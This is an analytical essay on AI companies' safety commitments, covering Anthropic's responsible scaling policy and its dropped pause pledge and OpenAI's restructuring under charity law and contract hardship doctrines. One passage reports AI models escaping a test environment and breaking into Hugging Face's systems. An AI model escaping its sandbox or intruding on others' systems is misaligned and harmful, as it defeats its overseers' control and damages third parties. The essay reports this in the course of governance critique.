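The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had one exception. In an extreme emergency, Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. *Responsible Scaling*, a review from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described this exception as "a narrow case".

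An ordinary commercial rival was not enough to trigger the exit condition. In a footnote on how to classify models, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 with version 2 of the policy. Williams and Freund explain the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Anthropic also reported that October that it had made small lapses under the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

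The new clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause no longer required a clearly bad actor or an imminent global catastrophe.

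Anthropic's clause was also looser than the model clause that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published in 2023. METR's clause, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes, let a developer continue only if the risk from others was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR's condition resembles the reasonable endeavors requirement in MUR's contract, but Anthropic promised to lobby only if it had decided to lower its safeguards.

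Anthropic changed other parts of the policy by ordinary amendment. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one. In May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

The policy still included the pause after these changes, and it also covered models that Anthropic had already trained. If temporary measures could not make such a model safe enough, Anthropic would withdraw it from use or, where the danger was theft, delete it. Anthropic thought these steps would rarely be necessary.

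### Version 3 and Karnofsky's defense

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment without invoking the clause, and it reversed the default. Under version 2, the company would pause unless a rival's recklessness excused it from doing so. In version 3, it committed to delaying its work in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it provisionally defined as models that could double the pace of AI progress.

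In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but did not commit to it.

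Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3, and his reasons differ somewhat from those in the company's announcement. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that his main reason was the old policy's bad design. He said that neither high risk from current models nor a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely had prompted the change.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that called for security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps by pausing for years. He doubted that pausing alone would help, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and Anthropic could not yet prove to governments that the danger was real. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company.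 He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed one, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He accepted that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the broken commitments, notes that he was not at Anthropic when it made them. He had worked with METR on the general idea in 2023, so he can speak better to what its designers wanted than to what Anthropic meant by its promise.

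### Whether the clause's conditions were met

Anthropic did not claim that the clause's conditions had been met. It named no rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Its statement that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" does not quite settle whether they had been met, because that situation was one developer pausing while others carried on, and a rival could meet the conditions before anyone paused. A developer with weak protection against biological misuse might have met some of them by 2026, but Anthropic did not argue this.

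Karnofsky's account makes it harder to argue that the conditions were met. He did not think catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high, which is difficult to reconcile with a rival posing a serious risk to the world. The thresholds that troubled him most were ones Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach within two years, but the clause required a rival to have passed a threshold or be about to pass one.

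The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a dangerous rival, but left the pause commitment in place for every other case, so even a valid use of it would not have let Anthropic drop the commitment altogether. *Classic Maritime* also raises a problem of causation. If Anthropic would have dropped the commitment however its rivals and the government behaved, it could not use their behavior as its excuse. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think unilateral commitments had ever been a good idea, but he was giving his own view, and the company may have had other reasons.

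### Risks the policy had already covered

Anthropic's policy already covered the three developments that the company listed in February 2026. One was that its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model was dangerous. Under the 2025 text, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. This rule settled how Anthropic should act when it was uncertain. But the company's main complaint was that it could not convince others of the danger, and the rule could not help with that.

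Another circumstance was the hostile political climate. The competitor clause included a promise to press the US government for regulation, so Anthropic had evidently considered that adequate regulation might not exist.

The last was the difficulty of the higher safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that security for ASL-4 would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had recognized from the start that some later safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. It had therefore actually foreseen the problem, not just been able to foresee it. This would defeat a claim under Article 62 even on Kolb's generous reading, and the car dealer in *Lloyd v. Murphy* lost on weaker evidence.

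Anthropic did not make the pause conditional on help from governments. It can reply that it never agreed to bear this risk alone, because it hoped to be working with them by the time it needed the hardest safeguards. But in May 2025 it still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It may have meant only the safeguards it had already defined, since it had specified little of ASL-4, but it did not warn readers that the rest might be impossible.

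Karnofsky acknowledges that in 2023 he believed security against state attackers would be out of reach if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought that the goal was worth agreeing on and that developers would eventually "figure something out". A promisor who takes that approach accepts the risk that nobody will find a solution.

### The power to amend

Anthropic's better defense is that its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission. If this power covered removing the pause, version 3 was a permitted revision and Anthropic did not need an excuse. The competitor clause supports this reading because Anthropic had put it in a footnote to the rule on amendments, which suggests that lowering the safeguards was one of the changes the board could make.

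The 2023 wording supports the opposite reading. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting its tests, but it could imagine a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as one involving a rogue state. Courts often read a specific provision as limiting a general one, because otherwise the specific provision would be pointless. If the board could substantially loosen the policy at will, Anthropic had no need for an emergency exception. However, an expectation about future updates is not quite a promise, and the argument is weaker still for the 2025 text, which had a broader exception.

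A promise also binds very little if its maker can cancel it at will. American lawyers call such a promise illusory. In 2012 a federal court in Nevada refused to enforce arbitration terms on the website of the shoe retailer Zappos, partly because Zappos had kept the right to change them at any time. Anthropic's power was more limited, since the company needed its board's approval and had promised to publish changes before they took effect. But the trust had only a right to be consulted, and nobody outside the company could block a change.

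Anthropic also did not have to give advance notice, as states leaving a treaty often must. Version 3 took effect the day the company announced it, so critics had no time to challenge the company's reasons before it acted on them.

Anthropic's earlier amendments changed how and when a pause would work, but version 3 removed the commitment to pause. To defend this as an amendment, the company must accept that the commitment bound it only until its board changed its mind. The policy's text allows that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "we commit to pause", and it would make the original promise much weaker than it appeared.

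### Whether dropping the commitment was better than using the clause

Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause when its safeguards were inadequate, which in its view would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause instead of pausing. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures, such as regular public reports on risk.

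They preferred the last option, although their first reaction to version 3 had been "rather negative". They objected that the clause would reward Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the risk, even when this was false. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that being honest about this was better than making a commitment it would not keep. They still worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

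The point about honesty is persuasive, but the objection to the clause also applies to version 3. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. It must now explain that reasoning in a public report and get approval from its board and the trust. These requirements may restrain it, but it still has an incentive to understate its contribution to the risk.

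Anthropic could also have published the new reports and kept the commitment until a rival met the clause's conditions. Karnofsky considered a version of this and did not think it was obviously wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, and because he expected that invoking the clause would cause little alarm. Other developers would then learn that they could scrap commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient.

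That is a reasonable prediction, but developers could draw the same lesson from version 3, since Anthropic dropped the commitment before the clause's conditions were met. Using the clause would at least have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and campaign for regulation. Williams and Freund also compare policies by how well they would work from 2026 onward, and Anthropic may have chosen the best of those policies and still have broken its promise.

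### The comparable clauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit pledge had no escape clause, but two of its other documents state what it will do about competitors. One is the Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

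These conditions are mostly stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. That clause also applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it set no minimum for Anthropic's own safeguards. However, Anthropic had promised to press for regulation, which OpenAI's clause does not require. OpenAI's minimum also depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. Both clauses let the company itself decide whether the conditions were met.

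The other document is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which a competitor's progress has the opposite effect. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

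The stop-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to give way to a rival, but its conditions are loose enough to make it easy to avoid. OpenAI could decide that the rival was not value-aligned, or that its chance of success was below one half, and outsiders would have no agreed way to show otherwise. The clause also shows that OpenAI foresaw the danger of a competitive race less than a year before it created its capped-profit company. It said what it would do if a careful rival was ahead, but it had no matching plan for a careless one until it wrote the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework.

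## Changing a charity's purpose and changing its methods

Charity law, which binds OpenAI's nonprofit, has default rules that apply when a charity's founders wrote no escape clause. A charity needs a grave reason to change its purpose but a much weaker one to change its methods.

### Charitable trusts and restricted gifts

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who must use it as the settlor directed. A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as education or relieving poverty, and may last forever. A donor can also make a restricted gift to an existing charity, such as money a university may spend only on scholarships for nurses. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, notes that the charity may not be free to switch to a use it considers more efficient or better for the public. If it switches anyway, the donor may have no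 right to sue.

Many charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, are corporations run by directors. Each states its purpose in its certificate or articles of incorporation. The directors can usually decide how to pursue that purpose, but they cannot simply vote to spend existing assets on a different one.

### The rules on purposes and methods

Cy-près is a court's power to redirect charitable assets whose purpose has failed. The name comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Lopez (2009) explains in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* that the old purpose traditionally had to be unlawful, impossible or impracticable. The donor also had to have a general charitable intent, not just a wish to support one particular cause. The court then chose the closest purpose it could find.

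Two modern texts loosened these requirements. Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000, and section 67 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* both added a fourth ground, that the purpose has become wasteful. The Code also presumes a general charitable intent unless an opponent disproves it, and section 67 requires only that the new purpose reasonably approximate the old one. Under Maine's version of section 413, published in the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres*, a trust that meets the test does not fail, and its property does not go back to the settlor's heirs. Lopez thinks the Code gives too little weight to what donors wanted, and would presume a specific intent instead. When he wrote, twenty-one jurisdictions had adopted the Code, but Delaware and California had not.

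The new ground, wastefulness, may be narrow. The New York Community Trust (2013) describes a reading under which a purpose is wasteful only if the charity's assets have grown dramatically, and only as far as the growth exceeds what the charity could reasonably use. Under that reading, if a fund for a village school grows from $1 million to $100 million, a court could redirect only the money the school couldn't reasonably use.

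Equitable deviation changes the terms on which a trust operates but not its purpose. Suppose a settlor founded a library in 1900 and told the trustees to invest only in railroad bonds. If the railroads are failing, a court can let the trustees buy other investments so that the library can stay open. The 1959 *Restatement* allowed this if obeying the term was impossible or illegal, or if unanticipated circumstances meant that obeying it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Section 66 of the current *Restatement* requires only that the change will further those purposes because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate.

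Section 412 of the Code uses the same test. In Maine's version, a court must also follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. To change purely administrative terms, it is enough that they have become impracticable or wasteful, or impair the running of the trust.

Courts have had trouble applying this distinction. A committee of the American Bar Association found in 1973 that courts often said they were using cy-près when they were only changing administrative terms. Other courts changed a charity's purpose and called it deviation.

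### When a purpose has failed

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people escaping from it. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, before the Massachusetts court had settled what should happen to the money, so neither fund could serve its original purpose. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the court directed the larger fund to the education of freed people in the South and the smaller one to Black people in need in and around Boston, rather than giving the money to Jackson's relatives.

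A charity's purpose cannot be changed merely because it has become a poor use of money, a California court held in the Buck Trust case. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. A takeover raised the trust's value to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend part of it in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986. It accepted that a dollar might do more good elsewhere, but held that this did not make it impracticable to spend the money in Marin. The decision came only from a trial court, but lawyers still treat it as the leading example of the strict view.

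Delaware's rule is at least as strict. In 1924 Mary Latimer put $5,000 in trust to maintain two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the trust held about $500,000, and the cemetery, which was running at a loss, asked for 3 percent of it a year for general upkeep. Laster (2013), in *In re Latimer Trust*, refused the request. Cy-près was not available because Delaware does not treat a trust for private graves as charitable, but he also explained that expediency does not justify using the doctrine. A Delaware statute lets a court change a charitable trust's purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any charitable purpose. The statute does not mention impracticability or waste. It concerns trusts, so it may not govern a nonprofit corporation such as OpenAI's, but Delaware seems to have little reason to be much more lenient with corporations.

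### When a term is only a method

The best-known modern case on deviation concerns the Barnes Foundation. Albert Barnes founded it in 1922 in a suburb of Philadelphia to teach people to appreciate art. He required that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them after his death. By the early 2000s the foundation was running out of money. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let it move the gallery to the center of Philadelphia, finding that nothing less drastic would save the foundation. The new building, which opened in 2012, reproduces Barnes's arrangement of the paintings. Critics said that the suburban setting was part of what Barnes had wanted, but the judge treated the setting as a means of teaching.

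The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital in Los Angeles for decades leased it to a commercial operator and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. Its articles of incorporation allowed other charitable work, and the clinics might have done more for poor patients than the hospital did. The court held that the corporation had a duty to operate a hospital and could not replace it with clinics.

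What each charity would be doing afterward explains these results better than the wording of its restrictions does. Barnes had tried much harder to forbid a move than the hospital's founders had to forbid clinics. But the Barnes Foundation would still be showing the same paintings for the same educational purpose, while the hospital corporation would no longer be running a hospital.

### Whether nonprofit control is a purpose or a method

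The December 2024 plan would have reversed the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, in which a nonprofit controlled the company that developed AI. A public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and fund work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit's directors could argue that they were free to give up control if it was only a method, but they needed grounds for cy-près if it was part of the purpose.

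OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives the nonprofit's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The current text dates from April 2020, a year after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, but the purpose clause does not mention controlling a company, which suggests that control of the for-profit is a method. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI also presented freedom from financial obligations as a way to focus on doing good, which makes even the nonprofit pledge sound like a means to an end.

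Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, argued that control was part of the purpose. She said OpenAI seemed to be claiming that it was changing only its activities, since the nonprofit would still use its share of the profits to benefit humanity. She found this plausible for a charity with general aims. But OpenAI's nonprofit had a specific aim, and its main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

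In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others made a similar case in *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. The letter relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's highest court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. It argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because money could no longer buy comparable influence over AGI. It compared the sale to a nonprofit devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

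In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he named nonprofit control among the safeguards. The signatories also asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn those safeguards into obstacles, a question that anyone claiming changed circumstances has to answer.

The text of the certificate favors OpenAI, but *Queen of Angels* favors its critics. Control is best understood as a method, but this nonprofit could not drop it without replacing it, because an organization can "ensure" an outcome only if it has some power over it. A foundation that paid for medical research would do good, but it would have no more say over AGI than any other large shareholder. The court in *Queen of Angels* did not accept health clinics as a substitute for a hospital, even though clinics are much closer to a hospital's work than funding medical research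 is to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

Even strong critics accepted that the nonprofit might not need to keep control of OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz wrote that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if it received fair value for its assets, including the control it gave up, and had a board on which most members had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. They said it should also monitor AI companies and report on them.

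### Whether the purpose had become impracticable

If the December 2024 plan was a change of purpose, OpenAI needed one of the four grounds for cy-près: that its existing purpose had become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that the purpose was plainly lawful and possible. They also argued that it wasn't wasteful, because waste requires too much money and OpenAI was complaining of too little. They doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit control would persuade a court that the purpose was impracticable, since the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI.

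OpenAI had evidence that its structure was a serious handicap. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. Other investors had made their money conditional on changing it. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI risked having to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025.

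This shows only that the structure made it harder to build AGI first. The Buck Trust's managers also had a better use for their money, and that was not enough. OpenAI had agreed to the $20 billion condition, so it helped create the threat. The existing structure had also attracted over $20 billion from investors, according to Chan Loui.

OpenAI's later statements weaken the argument further. By September 2025 it planned to keep the nonprofit in control, and its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required. If so, OpenAI had never needed to remove that control. It could also meet investors' objections to the cap on their returns without turning the nonprofit into a grant-maker.

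Even if OpenAI had proved impracticability, Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that a court would have found its proposed new purpose close enough to the original. Jackson's money went from ending slavery to helping the people slavery had harmed. Going from overseeing AGI to funding health care and education is a much bigger change.

### The reversal of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024, before the company published them in full. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. It said it had listened to civic leaders, Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

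Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta the response quoted above, which answered a petition from a coalition of nonprofits. They said that the plan was not a sale or a conversion, and that the mission would stay the same. They also said that the nonprofit's main assets were its interests in the company, and that it had never diverted them to private use. According to the lawyers, the nonprofit transferred assets to the company in 2019 in return for a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

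The response is persuasive about the revised plan, but it does not defend the original one, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The comparison with Mozilla is also weaker than it looks, because the Mozilla Foundation wholly owns its subsidiary, which therefore has no outside shareholders whose interests might conflict with the foundation's mission.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, told Frazier (2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*) that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. OpenAI had a legal duty to put the public's interest above profit, while an ordinary PBC would only have to balance the two.

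### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general addressed part of that objection. California signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection on nearly identical terms, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by several people behind the open letter, compared the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan.

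| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Over management as a whole | None | Appoints and can remove the company's directors, and can block unsafe releases |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | None over the company | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
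| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a careful rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate |
| Profits above the investors' cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No, but the nonprofit received a larger stake |

The most important surviving safeguard covers safety and security decisions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission in these decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

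Outside safety and security, the company may balance the mission against profit. The nonprofit can choose the company's directors, but nearly all of its own directors serve on that board, which weakens this power. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's board may one day give up the special shares that carry its control. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

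Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake in the restructured company at about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain put the stake at 26 percent. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better.

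The clearest loss is the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Altman had told Congress that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology had excluded it. Neither arrangement remains. The nonprofit can still block a release on safety grounds, but it can't withhold AGI on the wider ground that humanity would be better off if nobody sold it.

### How OpenAI has kept the terms

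The day after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter provided some in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted.

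Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed the restructuring, released the fullest public review of compliance in September. It found that OpenAI was keeping five of 20 commitments and presumed that the company was keeping eight more. It rated three as potentially broken and found compliance with two others partial or uncertain. The remaining two, a first public report on the mission and a second director who serves only the nonprofit, were not yet due.

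Its most serious doubt was about the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server in early July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain said it was unclear whether anyone had informed Kolter's committee beforehand. Such an incident may show poor judgment without showing that anyone put profit first, so "potentially" is the right word.

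The review also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company. Taylor testified in the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is close to the division of labor in the abandoned December 2024 plan. If the nonprofit ends up working that way, it will have changed its purpose without asking anyone's permission, whatever formal powers it keeps.

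### Deviation, cy-près or neither

The attorneys general negotiated terms for OpenAI's restructuring and promised not to object to it. No court applied deviation or cy-près to it, and California's agreement mentions neither doctrine, so the restructuring was not legally an instance of either. California's promise depended on OpenAI having given it accurate information and on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. This promise was not a finding that circumstances had changed enough to justify the restructuring.

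In substance, the result is closer to deviation. The certificate's purpose is unchanged, the new company has the same mission, and the nonprofit still has some power over how OpenAI develops AGI. The December 2024 plan would have changed the purpose, and it would probably have failed the test for cy-près.

It is less clear that the final version would have passed the test for deviation. OpenAI would have had to show that it had not anticipated needing so much capital, which is harder to show for the 2019 structure than for the 2015 pledge. It would also have had to show that the new structure furthers the mission. OpenAI says it does, because the company can now raise money on ordinary terms and the nonprofit has far more to spend. Not For Private Gain, although it preferred this outcome to the original plan, says the new structure plainly does not further the mission. A judge could reasonably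 have accepted OpenAI's argument about ordinary shares, much as the judge in the Barnes case allowed a new building. Giving up the nonprofit's right to govern AGI is harder to defend as a change of method, because OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern.

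## Adapting a promise rather than ending it

Charity law lets a court change a charity's methods while keeping its purpose. Hardship doctrines similarly provide for seeking new contract terms before ending the contract, when performance has become excessively onerous but is still possible. English contract law has no such doctrine. Frustration ends the whole contract, and a change that falls short of frustration leaves the promisor fully bound.

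### How courts came to adapt contracts

Refusing to adapt a contract can produce absurd results. Under agreements of 1560 and 1567, the owner of the Canal de Craponne in southern France had to maintain it in return for fees that were almost worthless by the nineteenth century. Lower courts raised the fees, but France's highest civil court reversed their decisions in 1876. The court held that judges may not replace terms the parties freely agreed, however fair the new terms would be (Lutzi, 2016, *Introducing imprévision into French contract law*). French administrative courts, which handle public contracts, were more flexible and let a supplier with unexpected costs claim a temporary surcharge, which kept public services running.

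German courts changed their approach during the inflation after the First World War. Rösler (2007), in *Hardship in German Codified Private Law*, describes a part-owner of a spinning mill who agreed in May 1919 to sell his share, with ownership to pass the following January. By then the currency had lost 80 percent of its purchasing power, but the buyer insisted on the agreed price. In 1922 Germany's highest court accepted that a balance between price and value could be part of the basis of a contract. It preferred adjusting the price to releasing the seller. Germany added the doctrine to its Civil Code in 2002, as section 313.

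### Four hardship rules

In the English text from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, Section 313 of the German Civil Code applies when circumstances that had become the basis of a contract change seriously, and the parties would have made a different contract or none had they foreseen the change. It must also be unreasonable to hold one side to the original terms, given how the contract or the law distributed the risk. That side may then demand adaptation, but only to the extent that the original terms are unreasonable. It may end the contract only if adaptation is impossible or the other side cannot reasonably be required to accept it.

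The section treats a false belief about the basis of the contract the same way as a later change in circumstances. Under such a rule, it would matter much less whether OpenAI's founders were wrong about computing in 2015 or the facts changed afterward.

Article 1195 of the French Civil Code reversed the canal decision for contracts made from October 2016. It applies when an unforeseeable change makes performance "excessively onerous", in the French Ministry of Justice's English text, for a party who had not accepted that risk. That party may ask to renegotiate but must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the two sides can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a court to adapt it. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, either side may ask the court to revise or end the contract.

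Article 533 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies when the basic conditions of a contract change significantly. According to the comparison published by Conventus Law (2020), the change must have been unforeseeable and not an ordinary commercial risk, and continuing to perform the contract must be obviously unfair to one side. That side may ask to renegotiate. If the talks fail within a reasonable period, either side may ask a court or arbitrators to modify or end the contract.

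The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for international commercial contracts, written by an intergovernmental institute. They apply mainly where the parties choose them. Under Article 6.2.1, a party must perform even if performance has become more onerous. Article 6.2.2 makes an exception for events that fundamentally alter the equilibrium of the contract by raising a party's cost of performance or reducing the value of what it receives. That party must not have been able to control the events or take them into account, and must not have assumed the risk of them. The official comment of 1994 suggested that a 50 percent change would probably be enough, but later editions dropped the figure.

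Under Article 6.2.3, the affected party must ask for renegotiation promptly and give its reasons, and asking does not entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract or adapt it to restore the balance between the parties.

| Rule | Threshold | Renegotiation | Performance meanwhile | Outcome if the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German section 313 | Serious change makes the original terms unreasonable | No express duty | Not specified | Adaptation, or an end to the contract if adaptation will not work |
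| French article 1195 | Unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous | Affected party may request it | Must continue | Court may revise or end the contract |
| Chinese article 533 | Unforeseeable change makes continued performance obviously unfair | Affected party may request it | Not specified | Court or arbitrators may modify or end the contract |
| UNIDROIT 6.2.1 to 6.2.3 | Events fundamentally alter the contract's equilibrium | Affected party may request it, promptly and with reasons | A request does not justify stopping | Court may adapt or end the contract |

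Sarrailhe (2016) points out in *A French revolution* that the French article, unlike many such rules, does not require the change to be beyond the affected party's control. A French promisor that helped cause its own difficulties might therefore qualify.

A party can't use any of these rules to escape an ordinary bad deal. In a 1978 case that Rösler describes, an oil importer refused to keep supplying a German city at the agreed price during the 1973 oil crisis. Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to adjust the contract. The parties had fixed the price, the importer had failed to build up reserves as the crisis approached, and the contract had only two and a half months left to run.

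### A month's rent in the pandemic

The same court applied section 313 to the COVID-19 pandemic in January 2022. A clothing shop in Saxony had closed for a month in spring 2020 under a public health order and did not pay its April rent of about €7,850. An appeal court had cut the rent roughly in half because neither side had caused the closure or accepted the risk of it.

The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that a landlord in this position has still provided usable premises, but the tenant may be able to claim an adjustment under section 313. The Federal Court agreed but rejected the automatic half share. It sent the case back for a judge to consider how much the shop had lost in sales, whether it could have reduced the loss, and what it had received from the state or insurers. The tenant did not have to show that the closure threatened its survival.

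Sharing a loss can therefore mean dividing it unequally. If state aid had covered most of the shop's losses, halving the rent would have been too large a reduction.

### Alcoa's aluminum

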